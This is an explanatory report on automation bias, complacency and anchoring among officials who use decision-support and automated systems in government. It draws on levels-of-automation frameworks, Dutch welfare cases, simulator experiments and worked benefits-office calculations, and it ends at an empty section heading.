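# Automation bias, complacency and anchoring in government decisions, from advisory tools to full automation

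## Levels of automation in government decisions

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, and so accepting the machine's errors. It often appears with two related errors, complacency and anchoring. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Anchoring means letting a value seen earlier influence a later judgement more than the information in that value justifies. These errors matter to government because public bodies use software to score, recommend, draft and sometimes take decisions about benefits, bail, child protection, policing and asylum.

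In this report, an "official" is the public employee, judge or police officer who decides a case or whose job is to check the machine. "Advice" is any output that reaches an official before the decision, whether a ranking, a recommendation, a summary or a draft. A common form of advice is the risk score, a number or band that uses data on past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a claimant having undeclared income. An official "overrides" advice by deciding to depart from it.

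A clear answer to whether errors grow as machines take over more of the work requires a definition of "more". A program that lists options for an official and a program that cuts off a payment overnight are both automation, but they leave the official with very different jobs.

### Five levels, from offering options to acting alone

Suppose a benefits office pays a claimant income support every month, and wage records from the tax authority show earnings that the claimant never reported. The records may be correct, or they may be out of date or belong to somebody else. The office has to decide whether to stop the payment.

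*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) distinguishes five levels of automation by how control passes from the person to the machine. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) applies these levels to public policy, adds everyday examples and identifies the biases to expect at each level.

At level one, the software shows the official the mismatch in the records and lists options for the official to choose from: keep paying, ask for payslips, suspend the payment for a month, or stop it. Van Rooy compares this to a navigation system that proposes routes to a driver.

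At level two, the software acts only after an official approves. The official now sees a single proposal instead of a list, in this case to stop the payment from the first of the month, with one button to approve it and another to reject it. Simmler and Frischknecht count this as an increase in automation because the software now selects the option it ranks best and presents only that one, though the official still has the final say.

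At level three, the software acts unless the official vetoes the action. It schedules the stop for Friday night and notifies the official, who can cancel it before then. The official still consents in a sense, but by staying silent, and only after the software has selected an outcome.

At level four, the software acts first and notifies an official afterward. For example, it may stop a claimant's payment on Friday night, and the official finds a notice in a work queue on Monday. The official may be able to reverse the stop, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

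At level five the software acts alone. It stops the payment without informing any official. The claimant may well get a letter, since "informing" on this scale means informing the person who works with the machine, not the claimant. The first employee to look at the case could be the one who opens the claimant's objection.

For the claimant, the largest change comes between levels two and three. If the official does nothing, perhaps because they are ill or have four hundred other cases that week, the payment continues at levels one and two but stops at level three and above.

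The border between levels three and four is less clear than it appears on the scale. Van Rooy illustrates level three with an email spam filter, but a typical filter moves the message first and leaves the user to retrieve it later, which is closer to level four. To veto a decision, a person needs time to intervene before the machine acts on it. If the benefits office gave its officials five minutes' notice of each stop, the software would have a veto function, but few officials could use it in time.

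Simmler and Frischknecht built the scale from older ones, taking four levels from a 1987 scheme by Endsley and adding "acts and then informs" from a 2006 work by Weyer. Other scales have ten steps or more, but Simmler and Frischknecht regard the exact number as a matter of precision and convenience. Their scale has no level for purely manual work because it classifies only work that people and machines share.

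They also distinguish automation from what they call technical autonomy, meaning how independently the software works out its output. Software has more autonomy when users cannot trace its steps, the same input can give different outputs, it learns from experience, or it draws in new data from outside. Automation and autonomy can vary independently, though they are often confused. A fixed rule that stops every payment once reported earnings pass a threshold can run at level five with almost no autonomy. A machine-learning model that keeps adjusting to new cases has considerable autonomy but may only suggest options, which is level one.

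### Four stages, and how they combine with levels

The five levels describe how a person and a machine share a decision and the action that follows it. Much of the work in the benefits office comes before the decision, when a person or a machine has to fetch the wage records and work out what they mean.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that can be automated into four classes, which later researchers treat as stages. In the benefits office, the first class, information acquisition, means pulling records from the tax authority and the population register. Information analysis means comparing those records with the claim and perhaps computing a risk score. Decision and action selection means choosing whether to stop the payment, suspend it or ask the claimant for an explanation. Action implementation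 means blocking the transfer and sending the letter.

Each stage can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can sit at a different level in each, so stage and level need separate names. For example, the office's software might fetch every record and compute every risk score without human help. The official then chooses what to do with no suggestion from the software, and the software blocks the transfer once the official has chosen. No single level describes this arrangement. It would look almost manual if judged only by the choice, even though everything the official knows about the claimant has come through two fully automated stages.

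Researchers combine stage and level into a degree of automation. Other things being equal, the degree rises when automation has a higher level within a stage or reaches a later stage. The benefits office would raise the level by replacing its "approve" button with a "cancel" button, and would move the software into a later stage by adding a recommendation to a bare risk score.

These rules produce an order without distances. One system can be more automated than another, but "twice as automated" has no meaning. Some pairs cannot even be put in order, as with two programs that the benefits office might buy:

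| Stage | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | High level: the software issues a finding that the claimant has undeclared earnings | Low level: the software highlights records that disagree, and the official works out why |
| Choosing an action | Manual: the official gets no suggestion | Low level: the software lists possible steps, and the official picks |
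| Carrying it out | Manual | Manual |

Program A does more of the analysis, while Program B reaches a later stage but does little there. To rank them, we would need to know how much extra analysis is equivalent to one step towards choosing, and nobody knows that. A researcher testing whether some error grows with the degree of automation therefore has to compare systems that the rules can rank.

### Where the discretion goes

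Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to judge an individual case. In the benefits office, the official might decide whether the claimant had a good reason for not reporting the earnings, or whether stopping the benefit entirely is too harsh for a small sum. Automation at the choosing stage reduces this discretion, and a study of Dutch agencies traces where it moved.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, start from the work of Michael Lipsky, who gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. He argued that their decisions effectively become the public policy they carry out. In the Dutch student grants department, officials used to know many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also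 decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study without a grant.

This department began using computers in the mid-1960s to store information about students and print officers' decisions. It later automated the steps in between, because automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. Printing decisions from a template requires fixed categories of decision, which require a standard assessment, which determines in advance which facts the office must collect. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Under a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the students' forms, and the computer made and printed the decisions. A person assessed an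 application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which computers play the leading role but people still take some part in each case. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy once people no longer take part in individual cases, a change the grants agency was going through around 2000 as students began to enter their own data. These categories do not match the five levels exactly. In 1986 the grant decision itself was already at level four or five, but typists still handled every form because the remaining human work was in a different stage, gathering information.

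The Netherlands automated speeding fines more quickly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. The country then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers generated the fines without human intervention. Under the old system, a driver who convincingly showed that a road sign had been missing might have paid less, but the new law did not allow for this.

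Bovens and Zouridis see benefits as well as problems in automating these decisions. Automation stops officials from penalising a student for owning a car, and research they cite from comparable agencies found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But they are concerned that discretion passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees, and who must settle what each vague term means for all future cases at once. When the designers of the student finance system wrote the rules on travel expenses into software, they chose one reading of the law, and an administrative court rejected it.

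Bovens and Zouridis studied agencies that make thousands of similar decisions under laws with an if/then structure, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow the same pattern. Stopping a benefit falls somewhere between these two kinds of work, because a decision tree can easily test whether earnings exceed a threshold but is poorly suited to judging whether the claimant had a good reason for not reporting them.

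### The level on paper and the level in practice

The grant officers of the early 1980s were responsible for assessing each application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. The department was formally at level two, since nothing took effect without an officer's approval. If the officers approved every proposal without reading it, the results were the same as at level four or five, apart from a short delay.

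The formal level of automation is what the rules, manuals and job descriptions allow the official to do. The actual level depends on what the official does with that permission and whether they have time to use it. The phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur this distinction, because it means that a person has a place in an automated process from which they can affect the outcome. It describes both an official who studies a file for an hour and chooses among four options and one who clicks through two hundred proposals in a morning. Legal tests of human involvement have to address the same ambiguity.

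Some Dutch municipalities now use Avola, a product that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to a person's data and advises a caseworker on the result. Many municipalities describe their software in algorithm registers, public lists meant to show citizens which algorithms the government uses. In the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application* entry, the Leiden region states that an employee makes the final decision. Rotterdam, which has used Avola since June 2022, likewise describes it in the Algorithm Register as advice to the employee. Around 80 municipalities use another program that supports decisions on benefit applications, according to the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* entry. These programs deal with people applying for benefits, whereas the running example concerns someone who already receives them, but the division of work between software and caseworker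 is much the same.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined how much such an entry reveals. They studied Avola in an unnamed Dutch city, holding interviews and mapping workshops with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. In its register, the city classed Avola as high risk. It also stressed that the software takes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say, which puts Avola at level one or two on paper.

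A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers exercise that final say. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they might have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation, for quality assurance staff to check, while agreement requires no explanation. They would then still have the full formal power to override Avola, but using it would take time and invite scrutiny. De Troya and colleagues work through a case in which out-of-date personal data leads Avola to a wrong recommendation, the caseworker approves it, and an eligible person goes without benefits.

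That case is hypothetical. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, and the researchers did not observe anyone using Avola, so the study cannot establish the level of automation at which the city actually uses it. The study does show how little an outsider could find out. The researchers obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, a document that the public register mentions but does not reproduce. The assessment's answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. Without an error rate, even a count of overrides would be hard to interpret. If caseworkers almost never departed from Avola's recommendation, that could mean the software was nearly always right or that nobody was checking.

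## Automation bias and complacency

Researchers plant errors in a machine's output and record how people respond, to find out whether those who rarely override it are still checking it. This work began with flight simulators in the early 1990s, and later studies of doctors, recruiters and civil servants still use its concepts.

### Errors in the decision, gaps in the checking

Automation bias can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. Suppose the benefits office's software recommends stopping a payment because of undeclared wages, but the file contains an employer's letter explaining that the wages belong to another person with the same name. An official who approves the stop makes a commission error.

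It can also lead to an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software might not flag a claim even though payslips in the file show a second job. The official, who would have read the payslips before the office had the software, renews the payment without opening them.

Complacency is checking too little before making a decision. An official who approves fifty recommendations without opening a file is complacent if the tool often errs, even if all fifty turn out to be right. Another official may read the whole file and find the employer's letter, but still approve the stop because they assume the software has newer data. That official makes a commission error despite checking thoroughly.

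*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes a study by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked the details less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their choices were not significantly worse.

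Counting missed errors is therefore not enough to establish complacency. Researchers also have to observe how people check, such as which records they open and for how long, and they need a standard for how much checking would have been enough. Many authors avoid this difficulty by merging the terms. Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably for simplicity, while *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) places both under overreliance.

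### Planted errors in a flight simulator

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same tasks with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this line of research.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered a red zone. Half worked from the map and gauges alone, while the other half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told the group with the aid that it was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right.

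Each participant faced 100 events, and the aid was correct on 88 of them. It stayed silent on six, each of which was a chance to make an omission error. On the other six, it gave a wrong instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while unaided participants missed 0.18 of them (3%). Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one aided participant followed none, and 23% followed all six.

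The instruments on the screen showed participants everything they needed to avoid these errors, and all of the participants later remembered those instruments as fully accurate. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both types.

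Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. It gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and lost about six on the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. If participants had kept reacting in the same way, the aid would have stopped improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five. The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect aid causes errors people would not otherwise make, but whether the aid does more harm than good depends on how often it fails.

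Professionals made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine alert system falsely reported a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

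### Constant and varying reliability

To study complacency, researchers have to give people a reason to keep checking an automated system and then see whether they do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a desktop simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

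The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. At high reliability the automated routine caught 14 and left two to the participant, and at low reliability it caught nine and left seven. After the fourth block, participants whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine had constant reliability continued to do poorly.

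When the routine's reliability was constant, its level had no significant effect on how well participants monitored it. People whose routine missed seven of sixteen malfunctions monitored it about as badly as people whose routine missed two. "Complacency" is a fair description because people who adjusted their checking to the error rate would have watched the less reliable routine more closely.

The researchers had predicted that constant reliability would be the problem, because they thought people form an early, fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. If officials do the same, a tool with a steady but mediocre error rate might get no more scrutiny than a good one.

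In another condition of the 1993 study, participants only monitored the system. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the system's reliability was constant or varying.

### Attention as the common root

That result suggests that people neglect an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) used this idea to connect research on complacency with research on automation bias. Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation bias as a shortcut that saves mental effort in making decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does, and that the two are overlapping effects of working with automation.

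In the benefits office, an official with a full queue might give less attention to whatever the software seems to be handling and leave some files unopened. If one of those files contains the employer's letter and the official approves stopping the benefit, this gap in checking has also led to a commission error. Even with the letter open on the screen, the official can miss it while thinking about the next case.

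Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, produced largely consistent results. Students working in pairs made about as many errors as those working alone, which is discouraging for offices that rely on a colleague's second signature. Telling students that they must verify the aid's output had no significant effect either. However, students who had learned about omission and commission errors in advance followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. They did not make fewer omission errors.

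A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti summarise, found automation bias even in single-task work and linked it to the difficulty of verifying the machine's output. An official who reviews one file at a time has fewer competing tasks than a pilot, but might still accept the software's answer because it is hard to check. Participants in the flight experiments could check a gauge at a glance, whereas finding out whose wages appear in a tax record may take several phone calls.

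### How researchers measure the bias

According to Romeo and Conti, researchers most often measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with wrong recommendations. The count is easy to make but includes people who would have reached the same wrong answer without the recommendation. Skitka and her co-authors addressed this problem for omission errors by giving the same events to a group with no automated aid.

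Another solution is to record each person's judgement before and after the advice, and count how often a correct first judgement becomes a wrong one. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, since people sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks later.

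The 7% and Skitka's 65% can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different things. Skitka divided the errors by the number of wrong instructions. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. If a tool were wrong 4% of the time, an official who accepted every wrong recommendation would score 100% on Skitka's measure but at most 4% on Rosbach's.

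A third approach compares accuracy when the advice is right with accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

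Those drops combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, separates the two by comparing people's diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6 points).

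The choice of measure can make the same behaviour look rare or almost universal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that researchers have done little detailed work on these metrics. A public body that reports a rate of automation bias needs to state the denominator it used and whether anyone recorded the officials' judgements before they saw the advice.

### Whether the effects persist with AI

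The simulator aids of the 1990s were simple programs, and people might treat modern AI differently. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare and three in public administration. The review found that people still follow wrong advice from AI systems. Professional experience gave the best protection, though experts sometimes followed wrong advice too.

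Of the 35 studies they reviewed, Romeo and Conti single out three that found no automation bias, including experiments with Dutch civil servants. Participants in those studies tended to follow advice that matched what they already thought. Three out of 35 may understate how often the bias fails to appear, because the review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

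There is less evidence about large language models, which produce fluent text where older tools produced a score or an alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using such a model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The trial is evidence that the bias occurs with language models. To test whether it is stronger, researchers would have to present the same wrong advice as confident prose to some people and as a bare result to others.

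### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows a machine because they never looked at the contradicting evidence. The paper considers this close to complacency and, where the stakes are high, a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, the person looks at the evidence but still defers to the machine, treating its output as more authoritative than the evidence or their own judgement.

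As an example of the weak form, they cite an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

For the strong form, they cite the pathology experiment, in which experts adopted an AI estimate that contradicted their own earlier one in 67 of 560 aided estimates. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. They also cite a cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among participants who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate themselves, compared with 44% of those who received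 advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

These examples do not show how people processed the information available to them. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give contradicting information too little weight or barely take it in. Someone may open a record without understanding it, so a log of opened files cannot be used to reliably distinguish weak from strong automation bias.

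Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias also requires that contradicting evidence be accessible. Evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction by making a proper effort. It is not accessible if reaching it would take unreasonable time or effort, for example because of the workload. They apply this test to reports that Israeli military analysts approved AI-generated targets within seconds. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were not due to automation bias and should be attributed to wrongful use of the system.

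The same test matters in a benefits office. If managers allow ten seconds per case, an official who wrongly approves stopping a payment without reading the employer's letter has not shown automation bias in this sense. The claimant still loses the payment, but retraining the official would be the wrong remedy.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Sceptics object that what looks like strong automation bias may be sensible deference, because an expert who is unsure has good reason to follow a tool with a good record. The objection is strong, as a simple calculation shows.

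Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant has undeclared earnings, and is right 95% of the time. An official working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. In 1,000 cases, they would produce these results:

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
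| Software right | 760 | 190 |
| Software wrong | 40 | 10 |

The official and the software disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, and the software is right in 190 of the 230, or about 83%. An official who always deferred to the software would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 200 when working alone.

The conclusion does not depend much on whether the software and the official make mistakes independently. If they never made a mistake on the same case, the software would still be right in 80% of disagreements. If they tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated records, it would be right in more than 83%.

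Following the software in a disagreement is therefore not in itself a bias. But the 83% is an average over all disagreements, and the official usually knows something about the case at hand. Suppose the date of birth on the wage record differs from the claimant's in 20 of the 40 disagreements where the software is wrong, but in only 5 of the 190 where it is right. The software is then wrong in 20 of the 25 disagreements with a mismatch, or 80%. An official who notices the mismatch and still relies on the software's general record is ignoring evidence that should reverse the decision.

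Jovchevski and colleagues answer the sceptics with a similar case. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but defers because the system has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the officer's low confidence does not excuse deferring, because the officer had good reason to doubt the system in this case.

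That argument is persuasive about the loan officer, but it does not cover every change from a right answer to a wrong one. They also argue that researchers can judge whether trust was excessive by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct. But in the calculation above, an official who had no case-specific evidence and sensibly followed the software in every disagreement would turn 40 correct first judgements into wrong ones. Researchers would record 40 negative consultations and a 4% rate of automation bias, although the official had cut total errors by three quarters. Researchers need to know what evidence people had before calling such changes a bias, and they cannot learn that from the pathology figures alone.

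### When checking adds errors

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and overturn correct advice. Suppose software recommends stopping 200 payments and four of the recommendations (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who examines all 200, catches half of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the 196 correct ones will fix two errors and introduce about ten.

| | Right recommendations (196) | Wrong recommendations (4) |
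|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | About 186 correct decisions | 2 errors |
| Reviewer overturns | About 10 errors | 2 correct decisions |

Without the review, the office would have made four errors. With it, the office makes about twelve.

The reviewer catches 50% of wrong recommendations (the detection rate) and overturns 5% of right ones (the false-alarm rate). The reviewer is therefore ten times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they remove. Review reduces the number of errors only when the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is greater than the ratio of right to wrong recommendations.

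The same reviewer would reduce errors if the tool were less accurate. If 20% of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewer would catch 20 of the 40 errors and add eight, leaving 28. This reviewer breaks even when the tool is wrong about 9% of the time.

More suspicion would not necessarily reduce errors. If a reviewer caught three of the four wrong recommendations but overturned 10% of the right ones, there would be about 21 errors. Better evidence could help the reviewer catch more wrong recommendations without overturning more right ones, or overturn fewer right ones. If the reviewer could see each employer's letter, still caught only two of the four wrong recommendations, and overturned just one right one, there would be three errors.

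This makes complacency harder to judge. An official who approved all 200 recommendations unread would miss every error and seem to have failed as a safeguard, yet would make fewer wrong decisions than the careful reviewer with poor evidence. Counting overrides would not reveal the problem either, because about twelve in 200 might look like healthy independence even though ten of them were mistakes.

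The office may still prefer the careful reviewer, because the errors are not equally harmful. Each of the two wrongful stops the reviewer prevents could have left a family unable to pay its rent. The ten false alarms let payments continue that should have ended, but the office may be able to recover that money later.

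## Anchoring on a machine's score or suggestion

An official can only accept or overturn a recommendation to stop a payment, but many judgements require a number, such as how much a claimant earned or how long a prison sentence should be. In these cases, a machine's number can move the official's own figure part of the way towards it, even if the official never adopts it.

### An arbitrary starting point

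In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel showed 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

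Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust it, but usually not far enough. Different starting points therefore lead to different estimates, each biased towards its starting point. They called this anchoring. People can also supply the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Their median answer was 2,250 when the sequence began with eight and 512 when it began with one, presumably because they extrapolated from the first few multiplications. The correct answer is 40,320.

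*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) describes a different explanation of anchoring that has since become dominant, in which an anchor brings to mind information that fits it. An official who sees a high risk score before opening a file might then think more readily of reasons to suspect the claimant than of innocent explanations. If so, the score affects how the official reads the evidence as well as the figure they settle on.

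The anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), expresses the size of the effect:

Anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors.

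The index does not show which anchor had more influence. To find out, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor. If such a group had given a median of 40 for the United Nations question, the low anchor would have lowered estimates by 15 points and the high anchor raised them by five.

### Public managers and judges

Nagtegaal and colleagues tested anchoring on public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined running a municipality's public relations office and set the maximum number of working days their staff could take to answer citizens' emails. Some first considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than two days, and others considered the same question for 90 days. Among the roughly 600 participants who received no help in resisting the anchor, the average limit was 3.69 days after the low anchor and 23.73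 days after the high one.

This experiment repeated one that Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli published in 2018, in which Italian participants set average limits of 31.82 and 53.07 days. The gap in days was almost the same in both countries, and the anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, was 0.23 in the United Kingdom and 0.24 in Italy. Measured in standard deviations, the British effect was more than three times as large (1.37 against 0.41), because the British answers varied less from person to person. Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the larger British effect, including differences in freedom of information law.

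Neither comparison included people who saw no anchor. British law gives most government bodies 20 days to answer information requests. If participants had that limit in mind, the two-day anchor may have caused most of the effect.

In *Cognitive Biases in Performance Appraisal*, Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2017) had 600 public managers and employees rate a subordinate's performance, with the previous year's rating as the anchor. The average rating out of 100 was 88.47 after a high anchor and 71.07 after a low one. Nagtegaal and colleagues found a similar gap in the United Kingdom, with averages of 88.24 and 69.69. These gaps are harder to attribute entirely to bias than the effect of a random number from a wheel of fortune on estimates about the United Nations, because an employee's rating last year is some evidence of how well they work.

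A prosecutor's sentencing demand also carries information, since the prosecutor knows the case. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment that removed this reason for following the demand by having a computer science student play the prosecutor. Judges who considered a 34-month demand gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a 12-month demand. The anchoring index is about 0.35, close to the result for the United Nations question.

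In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) told experienced legal professionals that the sentencing demand was random, and in another study had participants set it themselves by throwing dice. The sentences still moved towards the demand. An agency therefore can't assume that officials will disregard a score just because it has warned them that the score is unreliable. Judges have no correct sentence to check against, however, so the effect may be weaker for officials who can check their answer against evidence, such as payslips when estimating a claimant's earnings.

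### How far an official should move

Software usually knows more about a case than a pair of dice does, so an official has good reason to move some distance towards its estimate. This is justified updating, and only movement beyond what the information supports is anchoring. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

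Suppose an official in the benefits office reads a claimant's payslips and estimates undeclared earnings of €400 a month. The software then estimates €900, and the official settles on €650. The weight of advice is (650 − 400) ÷ (900 − 400), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the official had stayed at €400, 1 if they had adopted €900, and negative if they had moved below €400.

Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the official and the software are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is the official's squared typical error divided by the sum of the two squared typical errors. (The typical error here is the standard deviation of the errors.)

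| Official's typical error | Software's typical error | Best weight for the advice | Best final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €200 | 0.2 | €500 |
| €150 | €150 | 0.5 | €650 |
| €200 | €100 | 0.8 | €800 |

An official who settles on €650 has moved €150 too far in the first row, where their own estimates are the more accurate ones, and not far enough in the last row.

Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats giving advice a weight of about 0.5 as rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent. The table shows that this benchmark also requires the two parties to be equally accurate. They also cite evidence that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but this describes typical behaviour, so exceeding it is not in itself an error. Other studies they cite found average weights of 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for general practitioners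 using an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

In a benefits office, the software's estimate and the official's are often not independent. Suppose the software calculated €900 from tax records the official has already read, and the official has also found an employer's letter showing that some of those wages belong to somebody else. The software's estimate adds nothing to what the official knows, so the best weight to give it is zero. An official who moves from an initial estimate of €400 to €450 is anchored, even though the weight of advice is only 0.1.

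An official with automation bias might, in this case, enter the software's figure of €900 without working through the payslips. An anchored official does work through them but still settles on a figure too close to €900. Anchoring may cause a smaller error, but it is harder to detect because the case record shows that the official read the file and departed from the advice. Getting officials to open more files could reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

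### Both effects in the same experts

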